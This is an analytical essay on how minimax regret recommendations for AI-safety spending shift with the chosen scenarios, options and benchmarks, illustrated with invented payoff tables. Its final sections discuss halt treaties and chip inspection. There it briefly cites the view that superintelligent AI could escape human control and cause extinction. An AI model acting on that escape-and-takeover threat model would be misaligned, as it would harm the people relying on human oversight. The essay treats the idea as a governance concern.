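# Minimax regret in AI strategy: how the choice of scenarios and options settles the verdict

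## How minimax regret works

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between actions when nobody can say how likely the possible futures are. The decision-maker lists the futures, works out how far each action would fall short of the best one in each future, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule originated in statistics in 1951, and planners of public infrastructure later adopted it. AI strategy is an obvious candidate for it because governments, companies and funders have to decide how much to spend on AI safety while forecasters disagree by decades about when the most capable systems will arrive. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but changing the list of futures or the list of actions can change the answer.

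An *option* is a strategy that the decision-maker could adopt, and the *option menu* is the set of options that one analysis compares. A *scenario* is one way the world could turn out, outside the decision-maker's control, and the *scenario set* holds all the scenarios in the analysis. Each option has a *payoff* in each scenario, a number for how good the outcome would be. The best payoff that anything on the menu achieves in a scenario is that scenario's *benchmark*, and *regret* is the benchmark minus the payoff of the option taken. With u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s, the regret is

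R(a, s) = max{u(b, s) : b on the menu} − u(a, s)

and minimax regret picks the option a that minimises

max{R(a, s) : s in the scenario set}.

Regret is never negative, and the best option in a scenario has zero regret there. Because regret is measured against the best option available, an option that nobody chooses can still affect the choice among the others.

### The base table

Suppose a government has three options for advanced AI. Full speed means building it as fast as possible with little spending on safety. Moderate safety diverts part of the effort to safety work, and Heavy preparation puts safety well ahead of progress. The government considers three scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did or more. In the first, it does not arrive this century. In the second, it arrives and safety work determines the outcome.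 In the third, it arrives and ends in doom whatever anyone does.

The payoffs in this base table are inventions, there to make the arithmetic visible. None of them is an estimate.

| Payoffs | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 50 | 44 | 25 | 50 |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 5 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Doom whatever we do | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

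An option's regret in each scenario is the benchmark in that row minus the option's payoff. If transformative AI never comes, Heavy preparation has a regret of 50 − 25 = 25 points. If safety work decides the outcome, Full speed has a regret of 60 − 5 = 55 points.

| Regrets | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 55 | 20 | 0 |
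| Doom whatever we do | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Maximum regret** | **55** | **20** | **25** |

Moderate safety wins because its maximum regret, 20, is the smallest. It is not the best option in any of the three scenarios, but it is never more than 20 worse than the best.

Other decision rules use the same payoffs in different ways. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst payoff. The worst payoffs are 3 for Full speed, 2 for Moderate safety and 0 for Heavy preparation, all from the doom scenario. Maximin therefore picks Full speed because of a one-point advantage in a scenario where the world is lost whichever option is chosen. *Expected value* multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results. It requires probabilities, but rough ones are sometimes enough: if doom has probability zero, Moderate safety has the highest expected value whenever the chance that safety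 work decides the outcome is between about 15 and 49 per cent. *Equal weighting* averages the payoffs as if every listed scenario were equally likely. The averages are 19.3 for Full speed, 28.7 for Moderate safety and 28.3 for Heavy preparation, so Moderate safety wins narrowly.

Minimax regret differs from expected value because it ranks options by their worst regret rather than their average regret. Subtracting payoffs from a benchmark to calculate regret does not by itself change the ranking. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that a decision-maker who minimises expected regret makes the same choice as one who minimises expected cost. An option's average regret equals the average benchmark minus the option's own average payoff. Since the average benchmark is the same for every option, the option with the lowest average regret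 is also the one with the highest average payoff.

### Savage's proposal

Leonard J. Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) as a revision of Abraham Wald's theory. Wald wanted to act under uncertainty without using probabilities for the unknown state of the world, so he proposed minimising the largest possible negative income, which is equivalent to maximin. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage claimed little originality for his own version. Wald's typical problems were ones in which the best available income is zero in every state of the world, and the two rules coincide in those problems. Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret", which he thought was charged with emotion and likely to suggest that decision-makers must one day find out how much they had lost by their choice.

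Savage thought Wald's version, maximin, was untenable, and he argued this with the example of a ladder whose owner suspects a defect. Throwing the ladder away and buying another means a loss of 1 unit of value whether or not it was sound. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner throws it away because the worst case is then −1 rather than −10. That may be reasonable. But suppose a free test passes only 1 per cent of defective ladders and condemns only 5 per cent of sound ones (these rates are illustrative; Savage gave none). If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected value of −1.09, slightly worse than −1, so under maximin the owner still throws the ladder away, whatever the test shows. Under minimax regret, the owner follows the test, because the largest expected regret from doing so is 0.1, compared with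 a regret of 2 for throwing away a sound ladder.

Savage did not think that his own version picked the best option. He called it "at best a rule of thumb", and one of his examples shows why. Someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and losing costs one stake; refusing it when it would have won also costs one stake. The maximum regrets are equal. Savage's formulation lets the decision-maker randomise, and the rule then comes down to tossing a coin over a bet that, he expected, any reader of the 1950s would have thought a bad one. What everybody knows about engines has no place in the calculation. (Lotteries would alter the verdict on the base table as well. Drawing lots, with a 64 per cent chance of Moderate safety and a 36 per cent chance of Heavy preparation, brings the largest expected regret down from 20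 to about 12.8. The base table has only the three plain options on its menu.)

Savage would still accept the rule in some circumstances. If the minimax option's maximum regret is low, and the other options risk far higher regret in scenarios that are not close to incredible, then a person who chooses the minimax option can answer a critic by pointing to a guarantee that the critic's preferred option cannot match. In the base table, the minimax option guarantees a regret of at most 20. That is a serious argument against Full speed, whose maximum regret is 55, but hardly one against Heavy preparation, whose maximum is 25. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition, Savage had become more critical and counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day.

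### Why planners use it

Planners have been more favourable to the rule than its originator was. They often call it Least Worst Regret, and Anderson and Zachary cite proposals to use it for siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences. Each case involves what planners call *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties cannot agree on a model of the world or on probabilities. Anderson and Zachary's example is home heating in Britain, where hydrogen or electric heat pumps may replace gas, depending on government policy, technology and public attitudes. They see no reasonable way to put probabilities on the shares hydrogen might have in 2040.

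Doing without probabilities is also politically useful. A public body's choice between projects may decide whether individual firms succeed or fail, so it wants a clear-cut procedure that leaves no room for a charge of favouritism. That charge is easier to make when somebody has to supply probabilities, whereas a table of regrets looks more like routine calculation.

Another attraction of minimax regret is that it compares options only within a scenario. For example, a future with a large hydrogen network includes the cost of building the network, which is hard to estimate and doesn't depend on how many power stations the electricity planner orders. That cost can determine the planner's decision under maximin, but it doesn't affect regret because it lowers the benchmark and every payoff in the scenario by the same amount. Adding 100 points to every payoff in the top row of the base table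 would likewise leave all the regrets unchanged. Regrets must still share a common scale across scenarios so that the largest can be identified.

Anderson and Zachary tested how much this helps in a simple case with three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios. They drew the six costs at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by the smallest worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and choosing by the smallest worst regret gave 0.3286. With these random costs, the improvement is only about 4 per cent. The choice of rule matters more when one scenario is a disaster for every option, as in the base table, because the smallest-worst-cost rule then depends on slight differences between the options in that scenario.

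### Why AI strategy invites it

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across all intellectual work, vary widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Some of the gap comes from different definitions. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether such forecasts can be scored, that the panel's AGI must outperform a top-tenth professional in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

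Researchers still disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. The news site Cybernews put a single definition to 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent thought that nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, but sampling error would be unlikely to produce that spread if researchers broadly agreed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, likewise finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very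 different conclusions.

The recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers had underestimated the pace, superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it more, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight but not to dismiss it, since Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about AGI.

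Sarma and colleagues argue for preparing early because the harm could be severe if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, they note, the early spending will still have produced technical talent and ways of testing AI systems. Precaution also has drawbacks, which include money withheld from present problems, rules that favour large incumbents over start-ups, and an unknowable amount of research that never happens. In the base table, the harm from being unprepared appears as Full speed's regret of 55, and the drawbacks of precaution appear as Heavy preparation's regret of 25. RAND advises looking for actions that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, and minimax regret is one way to apply that advice numerically.

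Savage described a version of the rule for this kind of disagreement. He imagined a group, such as a jury, whose members want the same things but hold different probabilities, and who must act together. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much worse each option is than the one they think best. The group then chooses the option whose largest loss to any member is smallest. Suppose one adviser is certain that transformative AI will not come this century, another that safety work will decide the outcome, and a third that doom is unavoidable. Their losses are the same as the regrets in the base table, so the group chooses Moderate safety.

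Savage called this "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or ninety-nine do. He added that in practice the group would often be imaginary, with a single investigator reviewing the field's current opinions, including those that seemed reasonable and leaving out those that colleagues would surely think absurd.

### Deleting one scenario at a time

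An easy way to check how much the verdict depends on what the investigator includes is to remove one scenario from the base table, leave the remaining numbers unchanged, and apply the rule again.

| Scenario removed | Maximum regret: Full speed | Maximum regret: Moderate safety | Maximum regret: Heavy preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 20 | 25 | Moderate safety |
| No transformative AI this century | 55 | 20 | 3 | Heavy preparation |
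| Safety work decides the outcome | 0 | 6 | 25 | Full speed |
| Doom whatever we do | 55 | 20 | 25 | Moderate safety |

If the table leaves out the scenario in which transformative AI doesn't arrive, it no longer includes the downside of over-preparing. The maximum regret of Heavy preparation then falls from 25 to 3, and it wins by a wide margin. If the table instead leaves out the scenario in which safety work matters, Full speed is the best option in every remaining scenario and has zero regret. So three analysts who agree on every payoff but include different scenarios can recommend three different strategies without assigning any probabilities.

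Removing the doom scenario does not change the minimax regret choice, because the largest regret in that scenario is 3 and no option's maximum regret comes from it. Someone who thinks doom is almost certain gets the same answer from the full table as someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Maximin's choice does depend on the doom scenario. It picks Full speed when the scenario is included and Moderate safety when it is removed, because the worst payoffs then become 5, 40 and 25.

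Removing a scenario from the list is equivalent to giving it probability zero in an expected-value calculation. If the scenario stays, its regrets count in full, however unlikely it is, because the rule doesn't allow partial weights. Anderson and Zachary argue that in many cases a planner who adopts a minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities ends up with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios.

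Equal weighting also depends on which scenarios are included. Like minimax regret, it switches to Heavy preparation when the no-AI scenario is removed and to Full speed when the safety scenario is removed. Removing the doom scenario leaves the minimax regret choice unchanged but shifts the equal-weighting choice to Heavy preparation, which then averages 42.5, against 42 for Moderate safety and 27.5 for Full speed.

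## Why an unchosen option can change the verdict

Changing the option menu can reverse the verdict of minimax regret, just as changing the scenario set can, and the option responsible may be one that the rule itself rejects. Most theories of rational choice forbid this. They impose *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which has an exact form. Write C(M) for the option or options that a rule chooses from a menu M. Then

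if x is in C(M), and N is a part of M that still contains x, then x is in C(N).

Removing an option that was not chosen should not change the choice. Someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should not switch to steak because the pasta has run out. Economists often call this condition property α, the name Amartya Sen gave it. The statistician Herman Chernoff made it a postulate of rational choice in 1954 and criticised minimax regret for violating it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, note that a rule which always picks exactly one option satisfies the condition if and only if a single fixed ranking explains all its choices.

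Kenneth Arrow's condition on voting has the same name but different content. Arrow required a group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two, even if their opinion of a third candidate changes. The list of candidates stays fixed, whereas Chernoff's condition concerns changes to the available options while preferences stay fixed. Arrow blurred the difference by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the ballot, which changes the list of candidates.

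### A halt that the rule rejects

Suppose the government finds a fourth option, a Verified halt, which is an international agreement to stop building the most capable systems, with inspections good enough for each party to trust the others. Assume the government could bring it about, since unattainable benchmarks raise a separate problem. Its payoffs, invented like the rest, are 10 if transformative AI never comes, 95 if safety work decides the outcome, and 0 in the doom scenario.

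| Regrets with the halt on the menu | Benchmark | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 50 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 40 |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 95 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
| Doom whatever we do | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Maximum regret** | | **90** | **55** | **35** | **40** |

The choice changes from Moderate safety to Heavy preparation. The halt is not chosen because it is 40 points worse than Full speed if transformative AI never arrives.

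The halt raises the benchmark in the safety scenario from 60 to 95, which adds 35 points to every existing option's regret there. Heavy preparation is still 20 points better than Moderate safety in that scenario, and still 19 points worse if transformative AI never comes. But the rule uses only each option's maximum regret. In the base table, the maximum was 20 for Moderate safety, from under-preparing, and 25 for Heavy preparation, from over-preparing. With the halt added, both maximums come from the safety scenario, so Heavy preparation wins because it has less regret there. The regret from over-preparing is unchanged, but it no longer affects the comparison between the two.

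The halt's payoff affects the government's choice even when the government rejects the halt. Under minimax regret, the government chooses Moderate safety if the halt's payoff in the safety scenario is below 65, Heavy preparation if it is between 65 and 100, and the halt only if it is above 100. Revising the estimate from 64 to 66 would therefore change the government's strategy, even though it rejects the halt in both cases.

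Other rules do not behave like this. Maximin still picks Full speed. Equal weighting picks the new option, the halt, with an average of 35. Independence allows a new option to win, and the averages of the three original options do not change.

### Comparing options in pairs

Removing an option can have the same effect, even when that option has by far the largest maximum regret, as Full speed does in the base table with 55. Moderate safety wins when Full speed is included. Removing Full speed lowers the best payoff in the no-AI scenario from 50 to Moderate safety's 44. Heavy preparation's regret in that scenario then falls from 25 to 19, just below Moderate safety's maximum of 20, so Heavy preparation wins instead.

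With only two options, minimax regret picks the one whose largest advantage over the other is greater. Heavy preparation's largest advantage over Moderate safety is 20 points, and Moderate safety's over Heavy preparation is 19, so Heavy preparation wins. The Verified halt beats each of its rivals in this way: Heavy preparation by 35 to 15, Moderate safety by 55 to 34 and Full speed by 90 to 40. Yet minimax regret does not recommend the halt when all four options are compared in one table.

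Pairwise choices can even form a cycle. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. The following payoffs, also invented, have the same pattern.

| Payoffs | Programme P | Programme Q | Programme R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Scenario 2 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Scenario 3 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

P beats Q because P's largest advantage over Q is 20, while Q's largest advantage over P is 10. Q beats R by the same margin, and R beats P. A committee that compares two programmes and then compares the winner with the third always chooses the one it held back. If it compares all three together, they tie, because each has a maximum regret of 20.

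No preference order can represent choices of this kind. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a regret minimiser is indifferent between three of four actions, but when one of those three is removed, they strictly prefer one of the remaining two to the other. A theorist therefore has to specify what such a person would choose from each menu separately. A minimax regret study can still rank the options it compared, but that ranking may change if options are added or removed.

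Removing an unchosen option can also change the verdict when funders choose a set of projects rather than a single strategy, as they often must. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs and savings are additive. When all three are available, minimax regret selects only Y. If Z is withdrawn, it selects X and Y, even though Z was not selected before. In one scenario, the best set is Y and Z, which saves 4 units, so funding X and Y, which saves 1, has a regret of 3. Without Z, the largest possible saving in that scenario is 2, so the regret of funding X and Y falls to 1.

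The result also depends on whether the funder makes one decision or several. In another of their examples, going ahead with either of two projects means a loss of 3 units in one scenario, and not going ahead means a loss of 4 in another. The funder approves both projects if it assesses them separately, but only one if it assesses them together, because the worst-case loss from approving one is 4, compared with 6 for both and 8 for neither.

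### Why independence brings probabilities back

Anderson and Zachary prove that replacing the maximum with almost any other way of combining regrets leaves the same problem, unless the new rule amounts to using probabilities. Their theorem applies when there are at least three options and the rule scores each one by a continuous function of its regrets, provided that a larger regret never improves the score. If changing the payoffs of a third option can never reverse the rule's ranking of the other two, the rule must minimise expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities.

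The base table shows how the proof works. In scenario order, Moderate safety's regrets are (6, 20, 1) and Heavy preparation's are (25, 0, 3). If a third option improves enough to raise the benchmark in the safety scenario by 35, the regrets become (6, 55, 1) and (25, 35, 3). Neither strategy has changed, so under independence their ranking must stay the same. This holds for a rise of any size in any scenario, so the ranking can depend only on the differences between the two strategies' regrets, which are (−19, 20, −2) before and after.

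Anderson and Zachary then show that a continuous score with this property must rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets, with the same weights for every pair. The weights cannot be negative, because a larger regret never improves an option's score. When scaled to add up to one, the weights are probabilities, so the rule minimises expected regret and therefore expected cost. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three scenarios, Moderate safety beats Heavy preparation when 20p₂ is less than 19p₁ + 2p₃, whatever other options are available.

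The theorem doesn't apply to maximin because maximin doesn't use regrets. Maximin satisfies independence without using probabilities, but the doom scenario determines its verdict in the base table. Anyone who wants to measure strategies against a benchmark has to accept either probabilities or a verdict that depends on the menu of options.

According to another of Anderson and Zachary's results, any option that is the sole best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if a suitable new option is added. The new option has to do very well in that scenario and badly enough elsewhere not to be chosen itself. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme in medicine and energy that yields 100 if transformative AI never comes and 0 otherwise. The maximum regrets are then 55 for Full speed, 56 for Moderate safety, 75 for Heavy preparation and 60 for the crash programme. Adding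 the crash programme therefore makes minimax regret favour building advanced AI as fast as possible, even though the programme itself is not chosen. Advocates could introduce such decoys deliberately.

Minimax regret does imply probabilities of a kind if the decision-maker can draw lots between options. Its choice is then also the best on average under a "least favourable" set of probabilities for the scenarios, a standard result that Lim and Park (2026) use in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. They stress that these probabilities need not be anyone's beliefs and that they depend on the options available. For the base table, the probabilities are 51 per cent for no transformative AI, 49 per cent for the safety scenario and zero for doom. Adding the Verified halt and allowing lotteries over all four options shifts them to 62, 38 and zero, even though no forecast has changed.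 If lotteries are not allowed, there may be no such probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give a table in which none would justify the minimax regret choice.

They also consider measuring regret from the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best, which makes extreme options less influential, but they could not prove their theorem for this version. Under this measure, adding the halt to the base table still moves the choice from Moderate safety to Heavy preparation, by half a point.

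### What the axioms allow

Decision theorists have tried to settle which rule is reasonable by listing conditions, or axioms, and working out which rules satisfy them. Milnor began this work for choices without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum. Three of his conditions distinguish the rules discussed so far.

| Condition | Maximin | Equal weighting | Minimax regret |
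|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to every payoff in one scenario changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing the same scenario twice changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe the constant as a bonus or penalty from Nature. Planners rely on this condition when they use minimax regret to ignore costs outside their control.

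No rule can satisfy all three if it must also rank every option, respect dominance and treat the scenarios alike. Under those requirements, independence and the condition about constants force equal weighting. Anderson and Zachary's theorem supports this: independence turns a regret rule into expected cost, and treating scenarios alike makes the probabilities equal. But equal weighting gives a scenario double weight if the analyst lists it twice. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which kind of arbitrary change to the table should be able to alter the answer. Puppe and Schlag (2006) also show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different scenarios overlap. If every payoff in one scenario is lower than every payoff in the others, as in the doom row, the axioms no longer rule out ignoring that scenario. A similar qualification applies to minimax regret.

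To characterise minimax regret, Milnor replaced independence with a weaker condition, under which a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it beats all of them in some scenario. Takashi Hayashi (2008) later axiomatised a wider family of regret-averse choices, in which the decision-maker can also regard some scenarios as more likely than others. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought these models into one framework.

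Stoye's weak version of independence concerns options that are never strictly best, meaning that in every scenario something else on the menu does at least as well. Adding such an option either leaves the choice unchanged or makes the new option the choice. It cannot shift the choice from one old option to another, because it raises no benchmark and so leaves every existing regret the same. Analysts who disagree about whether to include an option that nobody intends to adopt can therefore check whether it would be strictly best in any scenario. If not, they can safely leave it out. The Verified halt fails this check because its 95 beats Heavy preparation's 60.

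Minimax regret is more consistent than people are when an added option is plainly worse than one already available. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) recounts an experiment in which 36 per cent of 106 people preferred a good pen to 6 dollars in cash. When another 115 people were offered an uglier pen as well, 46 per cent took the good pen and only 2 per cent took the ugly one. The ugly pen could not have changed a minimax regret choice, since it was worse than the good pen in every respect. The rule proposed in the paper does reproduce the effect, because it measures each option's margin above the worst one available and is therefore sensitive to bad alternatives. Minimax regret measures from the best option, which makes it sensitive to good alternatives instead.

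Stoye also treats the failure of full independence as the observable sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity, or uncertainty to which they cannot attach probabilities. Lim and Park use the same connection in reverse. They impose full independence only on choices whose payoffs depend on the data a study will produce. Together with their other axioms, this gives the decision-maker probabilities for the data, but no single set of probabilities for the underlying state of the world. Menu dependence therefore need not be a sign of careless reasoning, but a government that has reasonable probabilities for its scenarios does not have to accept it.

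### Splitting the budget

A government may not have to choose a single strategy. Suppose it puts 64 per cent of its budget into Moderate safety and 36 per cent into Heavy preparation, and each part yields a proportional share of its strategy's payoff. The total payoff is about 37.2 if transformative AI never comes, 47.2 if safety work decides the outcome and 1.3 in the doom scenario. The regrets are about 12.8, 12.8 and 1.7. The split guarantees these results in each scenario. Choosing one of the two strategies at random with the same odds would achieve them only on average, and could still leave the government with a regret of 20 or 25.

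Stoye's condition holds here. An average of two payoffs cannot exceed the larger one, so the split is not the best option in any scenario and leaves every benchmark unchanged. The original strategies keep their regrets, and the rule chooses the split. Another of Stoye's axioms supports such splits. As Gulko and Leung explain it, a decision-maker who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much.

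The economist Charles Manski has used results like this one to argue for diversification. He argues that when the evidence does not show which of two treatments is better, a health planner can limit the harm from either possible mistake by giving some patients one treatment and some the other. With only two options, minimax regret gives each a share equal to its largest advantage over the other, divided by the sum of both options' largest advantages. Heavy preparation's share against Moderate safety is therefore 20 ÷ (20 + 19), or 51 per cent.

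But that share is not the 36 per cent in the base table, where Full speed was also on the menu.

| Other options on the menu | Share for Moderate safety | Share for Heavy preparation | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 51% | 9.7 |
| Full speed | 64% | 36% | 12.8 |
| Full speed and an all-or-nothing Verified halt | 0% | 100% | 35 |

Full speed receives no money in any row, but including it moves 15 per cent of the budget from Heavy preparation to Moderate safety. Adding a halt that cannot be partly funded moves the whole budget to Heavy preparation. Diversification reduces the maximum regret and replaces some sudden switches with gradual shifts, but the budget still depends on options that receive no money.

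The assumption of proportional payoffs also needs to be justified in each case. Safety research may need a minimum scale before it achieves anything, so 36 per cent of the money would buy much less than 36 per cent of the benefit. Or the two programmes may help each other, so that a split does better than either programme alone in some scenario. The split would then raise that scenario's benchmark, and Stoye's condition would no longer guarantee that the ranking of the other options stays the same.

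### Does the dependence matter?

Manski does not think that violating independence is a fault. In *Actualist rationality* (2011) he argues that a decision-maker needs to choose well from the menu they actually face, which includes avoiding any option that another on the menu dominates. Consistency with the choices they would have made from hypothetical menus, he says, does nothing for anybody's welfare, so it gives them no reason to change a real decision. On this view, a government that can arrange a Verified halt faces a different decision problem from one that cannot, and it is no objection that they prepare for AI differently.

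This is a good defence when the menu is fixed, as it is for a doctor with two licensed drugs, but strategy for advanced AI has no fixed menu. A halt might be feasible for one year but not for ten, or among some countries but not all, and each version would be a separate option with its own payoffs. Two analysts advising the same government can judge different options feasible, and so recommend different strategies even though both apply the rule correctly. Manski's principle of using the actual menu doesn't settle this, because they disagree about what is on it.

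Sen's 1993 defence is that a menu can carry information. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a diner who orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but steak when frog's legs are also available. The frog's legs are evidence that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. In another of Sen's examples, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. His choices look inconsistent only to an observer who describes the slices by size alone.

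A forum post, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, gives an arithmetical example. You can have £10 if 1 + 1 = 2, or £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. The chance of winning the £30 seems slightly under a quarter, so you take the £10. Then somebody adds a third bet, £20 if the number equals 71 × 83 × 173. You now have good reason to think the smallest factor is 71, so you choose the £30 bet. A commenter replied that anyone who had already seen the third bet would choose the £30 from the original pair as well, so independence holds once the information is fixed.

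That reply also limits how far Sen's argument can support minimax regret. Learning that a verified halt is feasible could be evidence that governments can monitor large computing facilities, which might make Heavy preparation more effective too. An analyst who believes this should raise Heavy preparation's payoffs, and might then have a good reason to switch to it. But adding the halt to the table left the payoffs of the three original strategies unchanged, so the verdict switched to Heavy preparation without any new information about that strategy.

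Savage argued that a low maximum regret is a good answer to critics. If the government could have had a halt and transformative AI then arrives in a world where safety work decides the outcome, critics can fairly point to the 35 points it gave up by choosing Heavy preparation. So a feasible halt belongs in the table, and a government that rejects it should have to explain why. But the 35 points are a reason to compare Heavy preparation with the halt, and have no bearing on whether Heavy preparation is better than Moderate safety. Moderate safety would have fallen even further short of the halt in that scenario, but would have been 19 points better than Heavy preparation if transformative AI had never come.

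## Unattainable options used as the benchmark

Adding the Verified halt changed the verdict, but that assumed the government could bring it about. If other countries will never sign, an analyst might still measure every strategy by how far it falls short of a halt. The three real strategies then have the same maximum regrets as when the halt was available. Heavy preparation (35) ranks above Moderate safety (55), the reverse of the base table, although the government has the same options as in that table.

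Analysts can measure regret from three benchmarks. The usual one, which Anderson and Zachary use, is the best option on the menu. The most demanding is the best option conceivable, even if nobody could carry it out. The third falls between them and is the best that a planner with full knowledge of the scenario could do. If the menu is fixed, such a planner picks the best option on it for each scenario, so this benchmark is the same as the usual one. But knowledge can also make new actions possible. A government that knew safety work would decide the outcome might also know which line of research would succeed, and spend its whole budget there. Suppose this would yield 75 points, another invented number, and that knowledge brings no gain in the other two scenarios.

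| Benchmark | Its value in the safety scenario | Maximum regret: Full speed | Maximum regret: Moderate safety | Maximum regret: Heavy preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option on the menu | 60 | 55 | 20 | 25 | Moderate safety |
| Best with full knowledge | 75 | 70 | 35 | 25 | Heavy preparation |
| Best conceivable (the halt) | 95 | 90 | 55 | 35 | Heavy preparation |

In some problems the choice of benchmark hardly matters. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) concerns a designer who repeatedly decides what to reveal to someone whose beliefs she doesn't know. One benchmark is the best single-period payoff multiplied by the number of periods. The other is the most she could have earned over all the periods had she known those beliefs from the start, which is never less. She can approach both at the same rate as she learns. A government that chooses its AI strategy only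 once can't learn over repeated rounds, so the choice of benchmark still affects its result.

There is also no natural limit to how good the best conceivable option can be. If the analyst imagines, instead of a halt, an outcome worth more than 99 in the scenario without transformative AI, Full speed wins. Manski defends minimax regret on the grounds that a decision-maker only has to choose well from the options actually available. That defence doesn't apply here, because the imagined option isn't one of them.

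### Feasible for whom, and by when

A claim that a halt is feasible is of little use unless it specifies who would carry out the halt, by what date and with what chance of success. No single government can adopt an international halt, though it can propose one or pay for inspectors. A coalition of the United States and China might be able to adopt one, so a halt could be an option for the coalition even though it isn't one for either country alone.

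The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours a halt because its researchers expect superintelligent AI, if built soon, to escape human control and probably cause extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the Halt from the Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt on demand. The Halt would have to be global, cover every dangerous activity from training to deployment, and last for years, possibly decades. They expect it to begin with emergency measures or a short pause, which would allow time to set up a lasting moratorium.

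Barnett and Scher accept that the political will is missing, and they think the hardest step is winning over the main decision-makers. They also leave open how widely powerful AI could spread before an Off Switch became infeasible. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals are imperfect precedents, because AI will be very profitable before the point at which it has to stop, and the same data centres can do harmless and dangerous work. So their main request is to preserve the option. A government could add "help build an Off Switch" to its options today, but the payoff would still depend on whether others ever agreed to use it.

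Six months later MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it at once, but in November 2025 no country was about to do so.

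They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Delay matters too, because each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third of what it was. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, so the draft restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with the research restrictions, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

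### Doubts about verification and enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) raise the most detailed doubts about inspection in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think inspectors could control the chips they know about, by cutting the power if necessary, and could track new ones, because very few factories make them. The weak point is finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, because these need distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The limit in MIRI's draft is 16, about 600 times below the size that satellites can reliably spot.

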